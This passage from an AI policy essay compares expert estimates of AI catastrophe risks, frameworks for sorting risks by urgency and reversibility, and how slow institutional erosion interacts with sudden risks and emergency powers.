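Expert opinion does not point to a single type of risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The top five of 24 risks were nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

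The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each risk by 2030. Even with practical, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with countermeasures | Likely course |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Often sudden |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Often sudden |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Mostly gradual |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Mostly gradual |
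| Concentration of power | 11% | Either |

The last column is an interpretation, because the experts did not rate speed. Their 12% is also not comparable with the 11% break-even point in the cost example, because they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that it would be sudden.

The experts expected countermeasures to work better on some risks than others. With countermeasures, their estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, but their estimate for concentration of power fell only from 18% to 11%. One participant called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often in the best position to profit from it.

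These estimates are expert judgments, and they rest on a broad definition of catastrophe. It included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. Saeri and colleagues described the countermeasures only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The five-year horizon also gives more weight to fast risks, because a slow loss of human control might do most of its damage after 2030.

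### Sorting risks and sorting them again

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, matches responses to risks using urgency and potential consequences:

| | Localised harm that is easy to correct | Widespread harm that is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain it | Test and install safeguards before deployment |
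| **Less urgent** | Manage it routinely and review it periodically | Monitor it over the long term and adjust early |

Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. The report sets no numerical boundaries between the categories. It recommends particular caution about advances that could lead to superintelligence until developers have established adequate safety and control.

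The report applies the matching argument and improves on it by calling for regular reassessment, because risks are likely to move between boxes. If hospitals start to rely on an AI system that only a few clinics used before, the same fault becomes more urgent and more harmful. Better safeguards could move a risk in the other direction.

Reassessing a risk requires evidence that governments often don't collect. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, a risk could stay in the "less urgent" row long after it should have moved.

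Reassessment can also come too late. Before the financial crisis, falling bank reserves would have looked like a risk to monitor over the long term, right up until the banking system could no longer absorb a shock.

### How slow and sudden risks make each other worse

Slow erosion can weaken the institutions that must act when a sudden risk arrives, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040. Suppose erosion gives the preset limit in the cost example a 30% chance of failing, and a sudden change costs the full 100 if it fails. The limit's average cost in a sudden change then rises from 20 to 44. The limit also becomes harder to justify, because the break-even chance of a sudden change rises from 11% to 15%.

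Lost skills are one way this could happen. The World Internet Conference report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those whose AI tutor could give them answers did better during practice, but after they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had not used AI. Engineers could similarly struggle to run a power grid by hand after a cyberattack disables the software they rely on.

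Weak institutions also make emergency powers more tempting. The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that resilience requires the US government to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies, which it does badly. An executive order against a few AI companies is much easier. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures.

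Emergency powers can then speed up the erosion. If a government responds to a dangerous model by letting only two approved companies train powerful AI, it may prevent an attack, but it also makes the companies harder to challenge and gives more power to the officials who approve them, and citizens may have little say over either group.

Some emergency measures outlast the emergency. Terrorism with dynamite helped to expand government surveillance in the United States. By contrast, court rulings and executive action reversed the government's later attempts to restrict encryption. This suggests that emergency powers are less dangerous if courts can still overrule the officials who hold them. If AI has already weakened the courts' power to do this, a temporary measure is more likely to become permanent.

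Governments can reduce the danger by agreeing on the limit beforehand. A legislature could decide this year which test result would stop a model's release and who could order the stop, and could make the order expire after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it. Officials could then act within hours without inventing new powers during a crisis. The rule would still be precautionary, but the legislature would have adopted it through normal democratic procedures while those procedures were working.
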